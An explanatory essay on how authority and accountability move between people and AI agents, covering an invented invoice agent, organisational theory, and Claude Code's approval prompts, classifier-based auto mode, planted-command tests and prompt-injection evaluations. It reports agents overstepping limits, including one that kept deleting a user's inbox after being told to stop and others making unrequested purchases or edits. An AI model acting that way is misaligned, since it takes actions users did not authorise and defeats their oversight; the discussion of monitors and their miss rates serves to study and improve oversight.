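# How decision authority and accountability move between people and AI agents in organisations

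## Authority and accountability in an agent workflow

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, with tools such as files, databases or payment systems. When an organisation puts an agent into a workflow, it gives the agent some decision authority, which is the power to decide what gets done. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. A manager can transfer authority to an agent by changing a setting, but this does not transfer accountability, so an agent can make a decision that someone else has to answer for.

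In an invented example, a firm gets 1,000 supplier invoices a month. An agent matches each one to a purchase order and, without asking anyone, pays the 800 that are each under $5,000. The other 200 go to a clerk, who changes 4 of them and then approves all 200.

Work passes between a person and software, or between two agents, at several points in this arrangement. Each such point is an interface. In the order in which an invoice (or the firm) meets them:

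1. **Setting permissions.** The finance manager gives the agent access to the order database and the payment system, and fixes the $5,000 limit.
2. **Instructing.** Someone in finance writes down what counts as a match and how far a price may stray from the order.
3. **Approving a step.** At $5,000 and above the agent stops at an approval gate, a point at which work cannot proceed until a person or a program approves it. The clerk sees a proposed payment and a button.
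4. **Handing to another agent.** For foreign suppliers the agent delegates: it gives a second agent the task of converting the currency and booking the transfer, with authority to do that and nothing more.
5. **Reviewing the result.** At the end of the month an accountant compares the payments with the bank statement.
6. **Informing the supplier.** The supplier gets a payment notice or a refusal, and may ring up to ask why.
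7. **Correcting errors.** Someone recovers a wrong payment and, with luck, also changes the instruction that led to it.

The clerk's 4 changes are overrides, meaning that a person reversed or altered what the software proposed. She makes them at the third interface, but what she can notice there depends on the first two. For example, if the instruction lets the agent accept any invoice that fits within an order's total, a bad invoice that meets this rule reaches her as a proposal marked "matched".

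*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) lists what an organisation has to settle where agents' output enters human work: which outputs may enter, what evidence must accompany them, what uncertainty to disclose, what permissions the agents hold, what traces to keep, and where human judgement remains mandatory. The invented firm has settled the permissions and where the clerk must use her judgement, but it has not considered the evidence that reaches her.

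### The right to decide and control over the decision

The clerk's position fits a distinction from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Formal authority can come from law, a contract or a job role, and in the invoice firm it can also come from a system permission, but the person who holds it may not have control. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

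What separates the two in their model is information. A superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior can always overrule. If she has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. If she has learned nothing and he has learned something, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blind could land her with something much worse. Her expected payoff is

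E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the profit from the project she would pick if she knew everything, E is the probability that she finds out, e is the probability that the subordinate finds out, and g(E) is what finding out costs her. The term α measures how well their interests agree: it is the fraction of B that she can expect when he gets the project he likes best. In the first part of the sum she has both formal and real authority. In the middle part she signs and he decides.

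Note that rubber-stamping is the sensible thing to do here, given what she knows. The model has no lazy superiors in it.

Aghion and Tirole's model gives two results that bear directly on approval gates. The first concerns a superior with m subordinates, who gives each one attention E and whose cost of attention depends on the total, mE. She looks into each subordinate's work until the gain from further attention, (1 − αe)·B, equals its marginal cost, g′(mE). Adding subordinates raises that marginal cost, so E falls. The second result is that she gains less from looking when a subordinate improves. If αe is 0.80, perfect knowledge would gain her a fifth of B. If the subordinate improves until αe is 0.98, it would gain her a fiftieth, a tenth as much. Applying this second result to software is an inference from the formula, but it implies that a clerk would rationally give less attention to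 the work of a better agent.

Suppose a clerk has ten hours a month to approve 200 invoices, or three minutes for each. A nervous finance manager then lowers the limit above which invoices need the clerk's approval, so the clerk receives 400 instead of 200. She now has formal authority over twice as many invoices but only ninety seconds for each, so she quite possibly has less control than before.

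Her record of 4 changes in 200 invoices doesn't show whether she checked them all. She may have checked all 200 and found that the agent had got 4 wrong. Or she may have had time to check only 40, picked more or less at random, and found 4 errors among those. At that rate, the 160 she approved without checking would contain about 16 more. The override rate is 2 per cent in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to re-check a sample of the invoices she left unchanged.

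The 800 small invoices fit a different part of the theory, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can step in afterwards at a cost, but does so only when the loss exceeds that cost. If recovering a payment takes $200 of staff time, the firm will chase a mistaken $4,000 but not a mistaken $90. The agent's decisions on small enough payments are therefore final in practice, although the firm never decided that they should be.

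Part of the model does not apply to an invoice agent, which has no career. The model's subordinate is a person with perks and career prospects who works harder to find good projects when he expects to get his way, and much of the paper concerns how a superior can avoid stifling that initiative. The part about information still applies, because it requires only that one party knows more about what is up for approval and that the less informed party is short of time.

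### Answering for the decision

Suppose that one of the invoices the clerk left unchanged, for $9,400, was a duplicate. The supplier had sent it twice under two numbers, and the order was large enough to cover both. Her screen showed an order that covered the amount, but not the earlier payment. The firm paid twice, and an auditor asked about it in the spring.

The most useful definition of accountability available here is the one by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, because it is narrow. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that the word had come to resemble a dustbin filled with good intentions. He limited it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to hold the actor to account, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor has to explain and defend his or her conduct to the forum.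 The forum may then ask questions and reach a verdict, which can have consequences for the actor. Some forums, such as courts and professional associations, are not the actor's boss.

An arrangement that lacks any of these elements is weaker than accountability. A payment log that anyone in the firm can open provides transparency, which Bovens regards as a precondition for accountability but not a substitute for it, because nobody in particular is obliged to scrutinise the log. Consultation beforehand does not count either, because accountability concerns what someone has already done. Scholars dispute whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens includes the possibility of them, though he prefers the milder word "consequences", because this separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. His later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability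 as a mechanism, such as the auditor's visit, from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official and which the clerk may well have.

The clerk is clearly accountable by this test, because the auditor can question her, she has to reply, and a warning may go into her file. The agent is not accountable, because it has no obligation it could breach and nothing to lose, though its logs can supply facts for the first stage of account-giving. The finance manager who set the limit and whoever wrote the matching instruction could both be actors in Bovens's sense, if the auditor thinks to ask them.

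The clerk looked at a screen for three minutes and it showed "matched". She can explain that conduct, but not the match itself. Although she had formal authority over the payment, the matching rule and the software that applied it had most of the real authority, and she remained accountable. This is an authority-accountability mismatch, in which the party accountable for a decision does not control it.

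Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found the same pattern in interviews with 16 people who used AI systems at work in healthcare, finance and management. They use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for arrangements in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has shifted to the system. The interviews show that this happens in real workplaces, but 16 are too few to show how common it is.

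### A gap, or somebody to fill it

Perhaps nobody is fairly to blame for the duplicate payment. Matthias (2004) raises the philosophical version of this worry in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the condition that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts, being able to form a decision freely, and having real alternatives to choose from. This condition works well enough for ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the operating manual what the machine will do, and control thereby passes from the manufacturer to her. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

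Machines that learn during use disrupt this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer built a sound algorithm, which then changed its own parameters in ways that nobody could predict. Matthias concludes that there is a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over what the lift did to justly take responsibility for it.

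Unlike that lift, an invoice agent may well run on a model that stays fixed while it works through the month's invoices. But the argument depends on the operator being unable to foresee the behaviour, and this can hold for a fixed model too. Matthias describes neural networks as black boxes, whose stored information people can infer only from what the networks do. The finance manager cannot tell from the instruction she gave the agent how it will treat a smudged invoice with half an order number.

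Having a person check all 800 small invoices would defeat the purpose of the agent, which the firm bought so that nobody would have to look at them. Matthias makes a similar argument in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, saying that nobody would need such machines if each could have an expert to verify its output. This doesn't always hold, since checking a proposed match can take much less time than finding one.

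A stronger objection is that too many people share responsibility in the invoice case. The manager chose the limit, a colleague wrote the instruction, a provider (the organisation that supplies an AI system) sold a product that does not flag duplicates, and the clerk pressed the button. Each had a little control. If that is right, the problem is how to divide responsibility among them, and each has a reason to blame the others. It also matters what kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's gap into four: gaps in culpability, in moral accountability, in public accountability and in active responsibility. Even if nobody at the invoice firm deserves blame, somebody may still have the job of explaining what happened and preventing a repeat. For a firm, having nobody in that job is probably worse than having nobody to blame.

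In practice, organisations and the public usually hold someone responsible when a system fails. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over how the system behaved. The term compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation.

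Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally choked off the feedwater. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

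The operators did shut off the pumps, and Elish does not claim they did nothing wrong. She objects that a story which stops there leaves out the designers of the control room, the managers and the regulator, who all shaped what the operators could know and do. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which establishes that the pattern exists and how it works but gives little indication of how often it happens. Even so, the accident closely resembles the duplicate invoice. In both cases, a display left out the one fact that mattered, and someone took an action that was wrong in hindsight and could be traced to them.

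The remedy is therefore to make the clerk's duty, her right to decide, her ability to judge and her actual control match again. The firm could show her earlier payments to the same supplier and give her time to read them. Or it could leave the approval step as it is and make the manager who designed it accountable for duplicate payments. Requiring a second clerk to sign off using the same screen would not increase control over the payments.

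### Why a single level of autonomy says too little

An agent's autonomy can be rated with a single number, such as level 4, and its supervision set to match. Scales of this kind go back to work on undersea vehicles by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank. Their scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes all the decisions with no human input.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, saw that one number per system would not do. They wanted an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and pointed out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore distinguish four functions, each with its own level from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out.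 The invoice firm looks like this:

| Function | Under $5,000 | $5,000 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Agent reads invoice and order | Agent reads invoice and order |
| Analysing it | Agent matches them | Agent matches them |
| Selecting the decision | Agent decides | Agent proposes, clerk approves or changes |
| Carrying it out | Agent pays | Agent pays after approval |

The two columns differ only in when payment goes out and whether a person makes the final decision. For both large and small invoices, software gathers and interprets all the information used to decide. Someone who looked only at the decision row would therefore overestimate the clerk's control over large invoices.

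Their criteria for choosing a level mostly concern the person: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, and loss of skill. A clerk who has not matched an invoice by hand for two years may no longer be good at spotting a false match. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with their colleague Kaber that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the field should study real operating environments more and artificial tasks less. It is therefore safer to use the four functions as a checklist than to rely on them to predict how people will behave.

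A newer scale, set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), names five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for her views, and she may have no way to take control directly. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the scale and describes the last two levels. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when a specified risk requires her approval. At level 5 she is an observer, who can only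 monitor the agent.

The invoice agent is at level 5 for 800 invoices and at level 4 for 200, so neither number alone describes the whole month's work. Levels also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, lists several scales, including one where level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and the AI contributes only when a human invokes it. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the human, at level 3, where the agent takes the initiative. Two managers could therefore agree on a consultant arrangement and mean nearly opposite things.

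The scheme's best idea is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still have to consult its user before every action. Somebody therefore chose the level of autonomy, and that person ought to be among those who answer for the results. The scheme is weaker on who counts as the user, which Feng and colleagues define as whoever issues the initial request. The clerk never requested anything. She works at a checkpoint that the finance manager designed. Lee and colleagues have this situation in mind when they observe that the person interacting with an AI system may not be the one who chose its autonomy level or who benefits from it.

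### Five questions for each interface

Plain questions, asked about one interface at a time, therefore have to replace a level. Five questions are enough, and they are adapted from *Where Accountability Lives*, a study of coding agents by Farrag and Saber (2026). The answers for the approval of the $9,400 duplicate are as follows.

- **Who may act?** The clerk may approve or refuse, by virtue of her job. A role chart would name her and stop there. The agent may propose, and may pay once she has approved.
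- **Who acts?** The agent read the invoice, matched it, drafted the payment and sent the money. The clerk pressed a button.
- **Who must check?** The clerk. The gate compels her to press the button, and nothing compels her to look for an earlier payment, which her screen does not show.
- **Who answers for the result?** The clerk, to the auditor. The firm bears the loss unless the supplier pays the money back. Nobody has yet asked the manager who set the limit or the colleague who wrote the instruction.
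- **What record remains?** Her name, a time and the word "approved". The entry would look the same if she had spent an hour on the invoice.

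## Approving an agent's commands: Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A developer types a request, such as "fix the failing login tests", and the agent reads files, edits them and runs shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. A shell command can run a test, but it can also delete a folder or send a password to a stranger. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, which required the developer to approve every file edit and shell command. This put the developer in the invoice clerk's position, but the clerk gets 200 proposals a month and a busy developer may get that many in a day.

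### How a command reaches the developer

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, gives the name "manual mode" to this arrangement. An action goes through it roughly as follows.

1. The AI model proposes an action, for example a command that deletes the folder `build`.
2. Claude Code, the program around the model, compares the action with the permission rules in its settings. A rule can allow an action, deny it, or force a question.
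3. If no rule settles the matter, the mode does. Manual mode lets the agent read project files freely, and it stops most edits, shell commands and network requests for approval.
4. The developer sees the command and approves or refuses it.
5. If she approves, the command runs and the model uses the result to choose its next action.

The command on her screen may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports about agents and files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent approve its own actions because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

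### How prompts disappear

The least drastic way to remove an approval prompt is an allow-rule. If a developer writes a rule allowing `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, Claude Code in manual mode will run that command without a prompt. But many developers write much broader rules. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows any Python script, including one that erases the disk.

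By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for the shell themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules for programs like Python, which amount to nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed all or nearly all shell commands. Otherwise, about half did.

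Developers can also use bypassPermissions mode, which removes nearly all prompts and safety checks. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments, where the agent cannot damage the host machine. The first time a developer starts an interactive session in this mode, she sees a dialog for accepting responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. If she accepts, Claude Code saves her answer and skips the dialog in later sessions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode, and 62 per cent of users have used it or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

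Users approve 97 per cent of the prompts that remain. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The figure has the same weakness as the clerk's 2 per cent override rate, since careful reviewers would also approve nearly all harmless commands.

Anthropic contrasts this with the plans that the agent presents for approval before starting work, of which users reject 39 per cent. It's plausible that people read plans more closely than commands, because a plan describes what the agent intends to do and arrives when the developer probably has an opinion. However, the button for refusing a plan reads "No, keep planning" and prompts the developer to say what she wants changed. Many of those rejections may therefore be ordinary editing, so 39 per cent shouldn't be read as the rate at which people catch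 dangerous plans.

Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises its finding that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval roughly 20 per cent of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when something looked wrong.

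Anthropic describes trust building steadily, but notes that manual approval was then the default, so some of the rise may only reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences. There may also be a selection effect, because people who reach 750 sessions are presumably those for whom the agent has worked well.

Being able to interrupt an agent is a weaker control than approving its actions beforehand when the damage is quick. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

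Anthropic nevertheless argued in the autonomy study against rules that would make people approve every action, because they would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits" (the personal wiki jc-aiwiki reproduces the passage). The company sells the agent and gains if people let it run for longer. That is a reason to examine closely the evidence for what replaced the approval prompts, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

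### A classifier in place of the prompt

In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions that would otherwise need the developer's approval. Permission rules still apply first. Narrow allow-rules, such as the one for `npm test`, stay in effect, but Claude Code suspends rules that would let any code run until the developer leaves auto mode. Reads and most file edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

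When Claude Code itself queries the classifier, it sends the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier actions, except for simple lookups. It leaves out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions that someone has hidden in them cannot reach the classifier directly. This guards against such attacks, which are called prompt injection.

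The default rules block production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outsiders and many other actions. They let the agent install software that the project already lists as required and push code to the repository it is working in. After a block, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another approach or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts. If the developer approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with its other work.

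On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual mode as the starting mode for Enterprise plans and customers of the big cloud providers. By late November, the company's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan and provider, for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports the same, based on a check on 12 November.

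Manual mode is still the default for unattended runs, programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK (a toolkit for developers) and organisations using the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### One planted command each

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

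The 97 per cent figure comes from usage data, which show what people approved but not what they should have refused. Planted commands solve this problem because the right answer is known, and Anthropic could test the classifier on the same commands. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier let through. By subtraction, 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 by neither.

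| | Classifier blocked | Classifier let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a firm had required both the classifier and a person to accept a command before it ran, the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands. That is 800 more than a person alone (143) and six more than the classifier alone (937). Adding a person to the classifier raises the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

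Human review adds even less than people's own catch rate would suggest. If people's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, they should have refused about 13.6 per cent of the 116 commands it missed, or roughly 16, but they refused 6. Commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too, so a second check by a person is a poor substitute for a different kind of check, such as a sandbox that limits which files a command can reach.

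This calculation assumes that people would behave the same with the classifier as without it, but they might not, partly because fewer prompts could mean less fatigue. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Even at 17 per cent, a reviewer would catch only about 20 of the 116, for a combined rate of roughly 91 per cent.

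Against that, she would know that software had already checked the command, which in Aghion and Tirole's model gives her less reason to look.

In auto mode, a command that the classifier accepts runs without a prompt, so nobody gets the chance to catch the 6. Auto mode prompts the developer when the classifier has blocked something repeatedly. That run of warnings might make her more attentive, but it might also make her less careful. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the developer's systems, and someone who has dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss a real one.

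### How far to trust the figures

The gap between 143 and 937 is far too large to be due to chance, but it reflects a narrower comparison than "people versus software". The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose if a command wrecked it. A developer who sees her own database in the prompt might check the command more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual, so the result could be biased in either direction.

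Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of different commands planted. If there were only a few, the 110 that both sides let through might be repeats of just one or two. The announcement also doesn't include how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. A program that blocked everything would score 100 per cent on this test but be useless. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block, so the classifier evidently doesn't block everything, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

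The result also covers only one kind of prompt. People caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands when shown the command, and might catch more if shown its consequences, such as "this deletes 4,000 files, none of which has a backup". Anthropic compared its new classifier with its existing prompt, which doesn't show how well a better prompt would work.

Anthropic examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

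This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Developers chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ just because the pipeline flags more trivial things in one mode than in the other. Anthropic also doesn't report having people check the model's grades.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases and suggested fixes, after which the miss rate over all its attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves. Even in bypass mode, without the extra safeguards, Anthropic's latest models failed to resist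 only 0.09 per cent of the attacks on average, so there was almost nothing left for the classifier to stop.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points to the 11 per cent of commands that still got through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Even if 89 per cent of commands are blocked, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

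### What independent studies found

None of the independent studies here repeats the planted-command test, but they do support its account of people. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, most of them Claude Code users. Of these, 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Carefulness elsewhere hardly helped: among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, the share was still 61 per cent. (Approving finished code is a different interface, with its own problems.)

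Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70 per cent against 43). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The figures are self-reported and come from a sample that does not represent developers in general, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any protective effect from knowing about the risks.

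People also seem to overestimate how carefully they read permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7 per cent believed that they read the requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

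Ting Yan tested people and software together, outside coding, by asking 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 belonged to the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve or block each action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to them. The first group blocked 59.6 per cent of the excess actions, and the second blocked 53.9 per cent. The groups were small, so the gap may mean little, but the model's help didn't produce a large improvement.

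These failures occurred in human review, so they don't show that classifiers work badly. The model referred all 7 excess actions to a person, and people approved 46.1 per cent of them, even though 7 of the 10 prompts they saw concerned actions that nobody had requested. A shorter and more relevant list of prompts was therefore not enough to make people strict. If the model had blocked the actions it referred, as Claude Code's classifier does, it would have stopped every excess action, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the tasks required.

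It's debatable whether those approvals were mistakes. Some people may have wanted the lounge pass, and Yan separates what a task authorises from what a person would like. Personal preference matters less when judging approvals of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

A third group in the experiment wrote its own standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of the excess actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent was working, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. They were evidently reluctant to commit themselves in advance. Developers who use Claude Code have often made the opposite mistake, writing rules so broad that every decision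 is made in advance.

### What users expect an agent to decide alone

Whether a classifier stops the right actions depends on which decisions users wanted to keep for themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied this by using an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about agents carrying out tasks in ways their users had not expected. They sorted 6,623 such failures into 23 categories.

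Many of the complaints concern the limits of the agent's authority. Users expected agents to take ordinary steps within a task without asking, and objected to unnecessary requests for permission. They also expected agents to stop before consequential or hard-to-reverse actions, and to stay within the task and role users had given them. One user wanted advice on a document, but the agent rewrote sections of it.

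Complaints about agents that failed to ask outnumbered complaints about agents that asked too much, by 276 to 81. There were 498 complaints about agents acting outside the scope of the task. These counts don't show how often each problem happens, because people post about what annoys or alarms them. Mittal and colleagues therefore also asked 73 experienced users to rate written scenarios, with 14 to 17 people rating each category. On a scale from 1 to 5, unnecessary asking averaged 1.9 for severity, and bypassing security controls averaged 4.2. The categories that users rated most severe tended to be those they thought hardest to notice, and they rated failure to ask as both severe and hard to notice.

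The participants rated one episode of unnecessary asking, but a developer may face a hundred in a day, so their ratings aren't enough to conclude that agents should ask more often. Her annoyance builds until she writes a broad allow-rule, and then the agent no longer asks about dangerous commands either.

Auto mode meets only some of these expectations. It blocks production deployments by default, which suits the 65 per cent of Wu and colleagues' respondents who wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But 57 per cent also wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Most edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so auto mode would probably not have stopped the agent that rewrote the document. Plan mode, which normally blocks edits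 until the developer approves a plan, would suit that user better.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7 per cent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. By default, however, Claude Code's classifier lets the agent read a project's `.env` file, which typically holds passwords and keys, and send credentials to the services they belong to. This is convenient and often necessary to run the program, but most of those respondents might not realise that accepting the default means agreeing to it.

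### Who gained authority, and who still answers

| Question | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | The agent, once the developer approves or an allow-rule matches | The agent, unless a rule or the classifier stops it |
| Who acts? | The agent | The agent |
| Who must check? | The developer, at each prompt | The classifier, then the developer after repeated blocks |
| Who answers for the result? | The developer and her employer | The developer and her employer |
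| What record remains? | A transcript of the session | A transcript and a list of recent blocks |

The classifier has gained the most control over individual commands. A developer can overrule many of its blocks, but she has to name the specific danger. For example, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) does not lift the block unless she also names the branch. Other blocks stay in place unless she leaves auto mode or runs the command herself.

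People who write rules for Claude Code keep more power to forbid actions than to allow them. Their deny rules apply in every mode, but auto mode suspends their broadest allow rules. A prohibition that the developer types into the conversation is less secure than a deny rule because, although the classifier applies it, it may be lost when the software condenses older messages in a long session.

Administrators can set the starting mode for a whole organisation, remove auto mode, or tell the classifier which repositories and services to trust, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Garner Health, a health company, used one such setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic has gained authority too, because it wrote the default list of what to block, chose the mode in which most people start, and can switch auto mode off from its own servers.

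Accountability has moved much less. The classifier can't be held accountable for failing to block a harmful command, for the same reasons the invoice agent can't be held accountable for a duplicate payment. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. So if the agent wipes a customer database, the customer will hold the developer's employer responsible, and the employer will probably hold the developer responsible.

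In manual mode, she could at least say that she had seen the command, although the planted-command test suggests that seeing it gave her little control. In auto mode, the outcome may well be safer, but she may never have seen the command or chosen the mode. It would then be fairer to ask the administrator who set the mode why the firm relied on the classifier for production systems and which other safeguards it had.

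Answering those questions requires a record. Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the developer's machine, and by default the classifier blocks the agent from altering them. For most blocks, the agent receives only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", as the reason. The transcripts help only if somebody reads them, and just 20 per cent of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

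## Delegation from one agent to another

In the invoice firm, the agent hands foreign payments to a second agent, which may pass part of the job to a third. A developer using Claude Code sees at least some of her agent's commands before they run, but nobody at the firm sees the requests the first agent sends to the second. The finance manager decided to trust one agent and may be relying on several others she doesn't know about.

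*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a framework for such handovers that draws heavily on research on human organisations. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions that assigns tasks and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets roles and boundaries, clarifies intent, and establishes trust between the parties. Either party can be a person or an agent. Ride-hailing software, for example, already delegates to people when it assigns trips to drivers.

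Accountability is the doubtful part of this definition, because an AI agent cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense. It can take over only the task and some authority.

### How much authority to pass on

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven features of a task that a delegator should weigh, including its cost and how subjective success is. The features that matter most for authority are criticality (how much harm a failure would do), reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects) and verifiability (how easily someone can check the result). An agent can have fairly broad authority to draft an email, because anyone can delete a draft. Sending the email or deleting a database calls for tighter limits.

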